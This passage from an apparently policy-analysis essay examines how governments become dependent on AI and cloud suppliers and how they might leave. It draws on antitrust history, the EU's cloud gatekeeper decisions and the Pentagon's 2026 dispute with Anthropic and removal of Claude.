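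| Company | Early official warning | First attempt | Decisive lawsuit | Outcome | Years from warning to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1879 | Ohio won in 1892, but the company regrouped | 1906 | Break-up ordered, 1911 | 32 |
| AT&T | 1939 | 1956 settlement left the company whole | 1974 | Break-up agreed, 1982 | 43 |
| Google (search) | 2011 | FTC closed its case in 2013 | 2020 | Limits on contracts, 2025 | 14 |

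In all three cases, a first attempt achieved little, and well over half the delay came before the decisive lawsuit. The lawsuits took between four and a half and just over seven years. Suing earlier would therefore have helped more than faster courts.

Officials could also point to specific conduct in each case, such as the railway discounts or Google's payments. American law doesn't forbid a company from winning a monopoly with a better product, so it may offer no remedy when an agency gets locked in to a supplier that won its contract fairly.

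AT&T's history is also evidence that dependence can protect a supplier politically. The department that relied on AT&T argued the company's case inside the government, so the company didn't have to threaten to stop work on missiles.

### What the famous cases leave out

Antitrust cases that ended in a remedy are easier to remember than those that failed. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled for the company in November 2025 because the agency had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The delay had made the case harder to win, however strong it would have been in 2012.

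Warnings that never led to a lawsuit are harder still to count. Suppose officials issued 30 warnings about dominant companies, and three led to a remedy after an average of 30 years. A history of those three would give 30 years as the usual delay, even though the other 27 never led to a remedy. But some of the 27 might have been false alarms, so the 10% remedy rate would not be a fair measure of the government's success either.

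Famous cases can also make enforcement look slower than it has to be. J.P. Morgan and his partners combined competing railways in the Northern Securities Company in November 1901. The government sued within four months, and the Supreme Court upheld the company's dissolution in March 1904. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. A merger gives officials a date, documents and a chance to act before customers have adapted to the new company, whereas growing dependence on a supplier gives them none of these.

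Economists also disagree about how much the successful cases achieved. Crandall and Winston (2003) reviewed well-known monopoly cases in *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?* and found little evidence that the cases had benefited consumers. Baker (2003) replied in *The Case for Antitrust Enforcement* that a review of lawsuits would miss much of the benefit, which comes from companies behaving better because they fear being sued.

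### How much a supplier can grow in the meantime

Spending on cloud computing has grown by about 35% a year since 2023. At that rate, it would reach about four and a half times its starting level during a five-year lawsuit. Growth that fast is implausible over the 14 years of the Google case, because spending would reach nearly 70 times its starting level. But even one lawsuit can last long enough for customers to become much more dependent on their suppliers.

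The invented supplier described earlier starts with 20% of a government's AI work and gains 4 points a year. The rule that compares its share with the starting level triggers an inquiry in year four, at 36%. If officials sued at once and the case took five years, the supplier would have 56% by the judgment. If they first waited nine years, as in the Google case, it would have 72% when they sued and 92% at the judgment.

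Technology can change faster than market shares. ChatGPT did not exist when the Justice Department sued Google, but by the time Judge Mehta chose remedies, he thought AI chatbots were important enough to extend the ban on exclusive deals to Google's own AI assistant. The court could take chatbots into account because it held a separate hearing on remedies in 2025.

Rapid change is also a reason to wait, since new competitors might weaken a leading supplier without government action. Waiting does the most harm when customers remain locked in after the supplier loses its technical lead.

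Interim orders can limit the harm done during a long case. In November 2025 Italy's competition authority began examining a Meta rule that would keep rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. About a month later, it ordered Meta to suspend the rule while the investigation continued. The authority had to show only that the rule was probably illegal and that waiting could do serious, irreparable damage. Such an order risks harming a company that is later cleared, so it suits conduct that the company can easily resume.

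### Washington in 2026

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were asking for more government oversight. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, largely deferred to the White House, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of congressional bills to regulate or promote the industry. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards, but little followed. At the end of September 2026, after AI executives visited the White House, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted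 at White House* (2026).

According to the same Associated Press report, Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. Both times the damage was already visible. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". This fits the pattern of long neglect and sudden attention found in studies of government budgets. It is a bad sign for action on a gradual concentration of power in AI suppliers, which may never produce such a moment.

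On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It will coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and report to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Ferguson might have to sue an AI supplier, and he now works on AI policy with Michael, whose department buys from AI suppliers.

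Trump said that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which they would in effect police themselves. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that officials could use existing laws instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up a self-regulatory standards body, which Wimbish and Dayen describe as a step towards a cartel. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested letting the largest companies coordinate to slow development.

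Coordination among AI companies could make AI safer if competition is pushing them to skip tests. But an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could preserve their lead, particularly if they wrote standards that smaller developers couldn't afford to meet. A government could reduce that risk by approving each agreement for a limited time, restricting it to specific safety measures, and letting smaller companies object.

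Amodei has also said that the government and the public need a stake in AI. Public ownership of shares in an AI supplier would spread its profits more widely, but it could give ministers a financial reason to keep government agencies buying from it.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring tougher oversight and a federal standard. New committee chairs will be able to add dependence on AI suppliers to the agenda and demand documents from companies. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

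### State laws and the attempts to override them

States have passed the main American laws on advanced AI. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. New York passed a similar law that December. The California law also set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which could give researchers an alternative to commercial clouds if the state funds it.

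Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt failed too, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. A draft by a Republican and a Democrat would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

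Supporters of a single national law have a reasonable case, because complying with 50 different laws is hardest for small developers, the companies that might compete with the leading suppliers. But if Congress overrides state laws without an adequate replacement, a warning that produces no federal action could not lead to state regulation instead. Trump's order did say that the national law he wants should leave states free to set rules for their own AI purchases. Under such a law, a state could still require its agencies to record and test how easily they could leave a supplier.

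### Amazon, Microsoft and the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has taken the most direct action on concentration. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law for the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be named. The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*).

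The law had covered cloud computing from the start, but its automatic thresholds missed both services. One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and cloud companies mostly sell to other businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission opened investigations on 18 November 2025 and told the companies its preliminary view on 25 June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The final decisions came less than 13 months after the investigations began. It helped that the Commission only had to show that each service was a large, entrenched and important gateway between businesses and their customers, not that either company had abused a monopoly.

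The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for customers to leave Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and that the companies' investments in AI are reinforcing their position. Both companies will have to let users move their data continuously and switch between software services that run on their clouds, which addresses lock-in much more directly than a safety test would.

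Kirkwood points out, however, that few of the act's other rules were designed for cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the act suits the cloud market. An agency that moves its data must still rewrite any software that depends on functions only Azure provides. The companies can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, although a challenge doesn't automatically suspend their duties.

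| Measure | Date | Binding on companies? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law on advanced AI | September 2025 | Yes | Model safety |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | No | Limiting state regulation |
| EU fines for makers of general-purpose models | From August 2026, on the original timetable | Yes | Mostly model safety |
| American companies' voluntary accord | September 2026 | No | How companies develop AI |
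| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | No | Coordinating federal policy |
| EU decisions on Amazon and Microsoft | December 2026 | Yes, after six months | Concentration and switching |

Safety rules can affect concentration. A costly testing requirement might drive out small developers, while a duty to report incidents could help customers compare suppliers.

### Policy made through contracts

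Goodwin and Salem think contracts are replacing regulations partly because agencies buy AI for general "intelligence" rather than for one narrow task. People tend to trust a system's recommendations, so an agency can gradually let it do more. In practice, policy then depends on how officials configure the system and what the contract allows. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about such terms, which neither Congress nor the public had settled.

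American law exempts contracts from the public comment procedure for new regulations. Claimants could therefore object to a draft regulation letting software rank benefit claims by suspected fraud, but an agency can buy such software without asking for their comments. They may not learn of it until it flags their claims.

Losing bidders have a better route because they can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which must decide within 100 days. That is far quicker than an antitrust case, but the process mainly protects companies that wanted the contract. A claimant can't use it, nor can an official who thinks the agency is becoming too dependent on the winner.

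Goodwin and Salem cite Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act as a precedent for Congress limiting government purchasing. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee had warned that the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE were a security risk. Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018. After one year, it barred agencies from buying certain equipment from five Chinese companies, and after two years, from doing business with contractors that used the equipment. The second ban took effect just under eight years after the committee's warning.

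The second ban is the more useful model for AI suppliers hidden inside other products, because contractors had to check their own systems and report whether they used the banned equipment. Congress could require similar checks and reports to fill in a dependency register, without banning any supplier.

Section 889 has weaknesses as a precedent, though. Agencies issued its main purchasing rules as interim rules, which took effect before officials had considered public comments, so it did less for public participation than Goodwin and Salem's argument might suggest. It was also politically easy because Huawei had few defenders in Congress. The leading AI suppliers are American companies with lobbyists, employees and customers in many districts. A rule about disclosure or exit plans would provoke less opposition than a ban, but it would lack the foreign threat that united both parties behind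 Section 889.

### Where voters are not watching

Contracts attract little public attention, which may help suppliers. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and the control of large companies, but voters seldom follow them. Politicians therefore gain little by learning the details and tend to defer to managers, who know the subject and can lobby. Culpepper argues that this deference and their ability to lobby give managers more influence than campaign donations do. When an issue becomes prominent, politicians have a reason to oppose business, and managers lose much of their advantage.

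Culpepper's theory fits much of what has happened with AI. Child safety and catastrophic risk make headlines, and some states have acted on catastrophic risk despite industry opposition. The notice period in a ministry's cloud contract rarely makes headlines, and American legislators have done much less about it. The theory would also explain how suppliers could still get the contract terms they want after many of the candidates they funded lost in November 2026.

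Public attention is neither sufficient nor always necessary. AI was a prominent issue in September 2026, but Congress was still not acting. AT&T was broken up without much public demand. Government lawyers already had a law they could use, and competitors such as the long-distance company MCI had evidence and a strong commercial motive to help. A smaller AI company could help in the same way if a leading supplier's terms kept it from winning government customers.

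A law can also give officials a duty, in advance, to act on an issue whether or not the public is interested in it. The European Commission could investigate Amazon and Microsoft without asking the European Parliament for a new law. Legislators could use the attention after a large outage to pass a permanent rule on exit plans, which would still apply after voters lost interest.

### Whether democracies are able to do it at all

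In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal philosopher Veitch (2025) is much more pessimistic, arguing that democracies' failure to check economic power is built into their constitutions, which protect private property and allow great inequality alongside equal votes. Veitch cites the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who wrote that American voters were "powerless against owners", and concludes that "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question". In Veitch's view, authoritarian states will fail too, because AI can move across borders and cannot be frightened by punishment.

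The antitrust record contradicts the strongest version of this claim. Elected governments broke up Standard Oil and AT&T without abolishing private property, and AT&T's customers gained real alternatives for long-distance calls. Veitch could reply that Standard Oil's owners became richer and the economic system stayed the same, which would be a good reply if the aim were equality of wealth. But enabling a government benefits office to replace a supplier takes a much smaller change, and the record suggests that democracies can make changes of that size, though often slowly.

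Veitch's second argument is specific to AI. The law judges whether a person or company has broken a rule, but an autonomous AI system is neither, and threatening it with prison is pointless. Veitch uses the term "a-legal" for power that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. The clearest example would be software that runs on a decentralised network, controls its own money and has no identifiable operator.

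An AI supplier is a company with offices, bank accounts and contracts, so a court can fine it or order it to change its behaviour even if nobody can explain why its model gave a particular answer. Mehta's order on Google's AI assistant, for example, applies to Google itself. AI systems that no company controls could become a serious problem, and courts would have more trouble if governments began relying on them.

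In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that companies that control essential AI can gain influence over the rules that govern them, and that populist politicians may help them by weakening regulators and courts for their own reasons. Unlike Veitch, Fortunato doesn't think the outcome is fixed. But Europe regulates digital markets more actively than anyone else while relying on foreign companies for most of its AI infrastructure, and Fortunato asks whether a democracy can govern technology it largely doesn't control.

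That reliance matters most at the last step, enforcement. The Commission can threaten Amazon or Microsoft with a fine of 10% of turnover, but officials may hesitate to impose it if hospitals and tax offices would struggle with the company's response. AT&T had similar protection in the 1950s, when the Defense Department had no other supplier ready to take over AT&T's work.

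## Whether a government can leave an AI supplier

A government can threaten a supplier more credibly if it could manage without that supplier. An agency can usually stop buying when its contract allows, without an antitrust case or a new law. Replacing everything it has built around the supplier's product is harder. The best evidence of how long this takes comes from the Pentagon, which spent seven months of 2026 removing Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems.

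### What an agency has to replace

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, changing the model itself on a classified military network takes minutes. Adapting the software around it takes much longer, because prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, and developers have to test or rebuild every automated workflow that uses them. The Maven Smart System, made by the data analysis company Palantir, helps the military analyze intelligence and choose targets. Developers had built several of its prompts and workflows with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, according to Reuters reporting in Air Force Times, and one source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the system.

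The time needed to move data varies most. Claude was added to software the Pentagon already had, so changing the model meant moving little data. An agency that keeps its files in a supplier's cloud has more to move. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes a little over nine days, and staff must then check that the files are complete and that the right people can open them.

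A replacement also needs security approval before it can handle sensitive information. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

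Finally, staff have to learn how the new model fails. People who have used Claude for months know which answers to check. Kahn worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

| What changes | Work involved | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Installing another model and connecting it | Minutes |
| Software | Rewriting and testing prompts, workflows and automated agents | Weeks to months |
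| Data | Copying files, checking them and restoring access | From nothing to months |
| Security approval | Testing and certifying the new system | Months, possibly over a year |
| Staff habits | Learning the new model's strengths and typical mistakes | Months |

Some of this work can overlap, but approvals can form a queue. Suppose a security office can review four systems a month. An agency that changes two systems waits about two weeks. If every agency leaves the same supplier at once and 40 systems need approval, the last system waits ten months, however fast the agency's engineers work. An agency that tests an exit when no others are leaving could therefore badly underestimate how long it would take when the whole government is leaving.

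### The quarrel over Claude's military uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and it was the first AI model the military approved for classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

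That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon argued that the contract didn't need to mention mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, because the law already forbids the military from doing the first and the Pentagon's own policies restrict the second. It offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. An official also told Axios that banning these two uses left a large grey area, and that the military couldn't negotiate each use with a company or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

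Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to attack people without human control, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do. It said the Pentagon's offer included "legalese" that would let the military disregard the guardrails, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Both positions reflect a reasonable worry about power. A company that decides how an army may use an essential tool has political power no voter gave it, and existing law may not restrain a government that can use AI to watch its whole population.

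Trust had also suffered over the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, and that the question made him doubt the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

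On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The government was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger or as a supplier it could not do without.

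Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. It first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public, according to Scientific American.

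### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. One, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an adversary might sabotage those systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

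On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was therefore excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

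Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law. She found that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. But Lin rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

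The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a hostile motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The question was what Anthropic could do to Claude, whatever its intentions. The majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

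The two courts considered how much control Anthropic keeps over a model the military has already installed. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't alter the installed model, shut it down or read the military's prompts. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Government lawyers argued that models are too "enormous and opaque" to check like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The appeals court's majority pointed out that the military needs new versions and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

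A supplier that can't switch off an installed model can still refuse to replace it with a newer one. The customer's model then gradually falls behind, but the customer has months to find an alternative. An agency that uses a model through the supplier's cloud could lose access in an afternoon.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.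 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Seven months to remove Claude

Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". With a dependency register, the department could have looked up its dependencies before it started switching anything off.

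Contractors moved quickly too. An investor told CNBC that ten defence start-ups in its portfolio had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. But because models can be hidden inside other products, some companies didn't know what they had to remove. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on products made partly with Anthropic's tools.

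The Pentagon was much slower. A memo in early March gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Two sources told CBS News that the military was by then using Claude in strikes on Iran, which had begun the weekend after Trump's order. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). But in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

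Many users didn't want to switch. Staff and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than its rivals, and one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. Developers could lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data, and some people went back to doing such work by hand in Excel. At another federal agency, the chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

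Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that the work in Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August. 정 puts the delay at about two months, but Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts it at a little over one, which fits the dates better.

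There may be exceptions. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Seven months is long for a tool that takes minutes to uninstall, but much shorter than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon had an order from the president, and by the end of July 2025 it had already signed agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals. An ordinary agency with one supplier and no deadline would probably take longer.

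How much replacing Claude hurt the Pentagon's work is harder to judge. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok faster. Both men were responsible for the change, and the staff who complained to Reuters were attached to the old tool. They could also all be right, since the rivals' models improved between spring and autumn. Comparing staff's speed and error rates on the same tasks before and after the change would give better evidence than these opinions.

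### Whether states outmatch AI companies

The essay *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State* argues that people who work on AI wrongly imagine its future as a contest between companies in which governments play no active part. Some researchers join the company they trust most, to help it win. But a winning company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to control every government, and the essay asks why governments would let it.

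The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports much of this. Within days of a social media post, agencies cut off Anthropic, contractors looked for alternatives, and more than a hundred corporate customers asked the company what the measures meant for them. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. It sued and partly won, but it couldn't remain a Pentagon supplier.

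The government could punish Anthropic, but it had not compelled the company to provide Claude without restrictions, which was what it originally wanted. It also kept using Claude in a war that began right after the ban, because it had no replacement ready. It could leave within months largely because several companies sold models of similar quality. If one company were far ahead, as in Ajeya Cotra's scenario, a government that left it would have to accept much weaker AI than its enemies might have.

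A state is also strongest in an open confrontation. A supplier that gains power gradually doesn't have to defeat or control the government, as long as officials keep finding it cheaper to renew its contract than to leave. The essay is probably right that researchers underrate what a determined state can do to a company, but that doesn't show whether the state would notice a supplier that never gave it a reason to fight.

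The Pentagon acted after a dispute with Anthropic, not because it had found itself too dependent on the company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March, three days after Trump's order. Michael did not say until September that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, with or without a dispute. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon might rely on Claude even more today, and fewer people would have asked how it could leave.

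The executive also acted without the legislature. Hegseth sent letters to congressional committees, as the 2010 law required, but Congress didn't choose the supplier, set the terms or decide whether the restrictions were reasonable. A president's power to drive out a supplier in a week isn't the same as democratic control of suppliers. If Henderson is right about the incentives, suppliers may become more reluctant to refuse a government's demands, including those a legislature would want them to refuse.

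### The Dutch tax authority

The Dutch government became more dependent on Microsoft even after the Court of Audit warned about unassessed cloud risks. Despite criticism in parliament, the tax authority decided to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud. Eugène Heijnen, the state secretary responsible, told legislators that no European alternative met the technical, legal and functional requirements, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*.

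Heijnen had a practical case. Employees had complained that the existing system was inefficient and hard to use, and the tax authority would keep sensitive documents on its own servers. Critics worried about complying with European privacy law if data left the EU, and about the cost of changing supplier later.

The Dutch choice was harder than the Pentagon's in two ways. First, the Pentagon replaced a model, and AI suppliers compete most closely on models. A digital workplace combines email, documents, user accounts and other services, so a rival has to match many products at once. Second, the Pentagon could replace one American company with another, and it kept Palantir, which handled the replacement in Maven. The Dutch critics wanted to avoid American suppliers, which ruled out most of the market.

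Whether an alternative is suitable depends on the requirements. If a requirement describes a feature that only Microsoft offers, no competitor can meet it, even if staff could work well without that feature. The tax authority could publish which requirements each European product failed and what fixing each failure would cost. Parliament could then decide whether to relax a requirement, pay for a missing feature or accept Microsoft.

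Governments elsewhere in Europe have had mixed results replacing Microsoft software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving about 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in October 2025. Munich moved about 15,000 city computers to the free operating system Linux, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows. A government that wants an alternative may have to support it for years after the switch.

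### Contracts and rehearsals

The cheapest time for an agency to protect its ability to switch suppliers is when it first signs a contract. *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy* (Chhimpa, 2025) recommends clauses that guarantee an agency can leave, access its data and move it elsewhere. Britain's standard contracts for government cloud services already require an exit plan and access to data when the contract ends.

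To switch AI suppliers, a government needs a right to more than its data. Pentagon staff still had their data but faced losing the workflows and agents they had built around Claude. A contract could require the supplier to hand over every prompt, workflow and test in a form that another company's product can read, and to help during the transition. Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon such help, but a government shouldn't have to rely on a supplier's goodwill during a dispute.

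An agency with a contractual right to leave its AI supplier may still be unable to do so, and it can test this by rehearsing the switch. For example, a benefits office could process 5% of its letters with a second model for a month each year and record how long the change took, which software failed and whether the answers got worse.

Suppose the office would need twelve months to leave its supplier without preparation but only three if it rehearsed every year, and each month of disruption costs €5 million. Rehearsing would save €45 million if the office had to leave. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the expected saving is €900,000 a year, so an annual rehearsal that costs €400,000 is worth the money. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected saving is only €225,000, which is less than the rehearsal costs. The rehearsal could still pay for itself if the supplier offers a lower price because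 it knows the office can leave.

### Several suppliers and in-house work

Michael's main lesson from the dispute was to use several models. That helps only if they can replace one another. If the Pentagon uses ChatGPT for intelligence analysis, Grok for logistics and Gemini for writing software, it has three suppliers but no substitute ready for any job. A better arrangement would have at least two models approved and tested for each essential job, even if one does most of it. They should also run in different clouds, or a single cloud failure could stop both.

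Using several suppliers protects less well against the government itself. If every supplier has to accept the same terms, switching suppliers won't restore a limit that the government wanted to remove.

Few governments could afford to train a model as good as the leading ones, but many could build the software that connects models to their services. If an agency owns its prompts, workflows and tests, it can switch models without asking a company like Palantir to rebuild the product.

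Government platforms can be frustrating, though. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil didn't let users build agents or connect it to their email. With a personal Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Staff who find the government tool that slow have a strong reason to ask for a supplier's finished product, which would be harder for the government to leave.

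### Open-weight models

An agency can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and the maker can't withdraw it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best open-weight model on 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka calculated the gap from benchmark scores, which may not reflect how well a model handles pension letters or intelligence reports. The gap can be wider for particular skills. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

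For most public services, using an open-weight model that is three months behind is a small disadvantage. If security approval for a new model takes a year, that delay sets an agency back more than choosing an open-weight model does. The lag would matter more to an army or a cyber defence team whose opponents use the newest models. It could also matter much more if AI progress accelerated.

National security could rule out the best open-weight models for some governments. An American agency that won't use a Chinese model would have to choose Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about six months behind. Amazon is also the largest cloud company, so an agency that switched to Ergo and ran it on Amazon's machines would become more reliant on one of its biggest suppliers. It could avoid this by running the model in its own data centre, but it would need chips, engineers and a budget for replacing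 both.

Agencies that use open-weight models also depend on companies to keep releasing them. If the companies stopped, agencies could keep the versions they had, but these would become outdated, as the Pentagon's installed copy of Claude would have without updates. A government that relies on open-weight models to be able to leave a supplier could therefore help fund new ones, perhaps jointly with other countries.

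### National AI clouds

Some governments are investing in domestic AI infrastructure. Chhimpa lists Canada's programme of up to 2 billion Canadian dollars and a British package of more than £2 billion. Such projects can reduce the risk that a foreign government will cut off a country's access to AI. Chhimpa argues that they can also create new lock-in at home through opaque partnerships between officials and companies, which citizens find even harder to challenge.

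A national cloud may also leave a government dependent on the same supplier's technology. France's Bleu cloud belongs to the French companies Capgemini and Orange, but it offers Microsoft's products. Bleu's customers would still have to rewrite their applications to leave Microsoft's software, even though a French company runs the data centre. Microsoft also helped build and run Abu Dhabi's national cloud.

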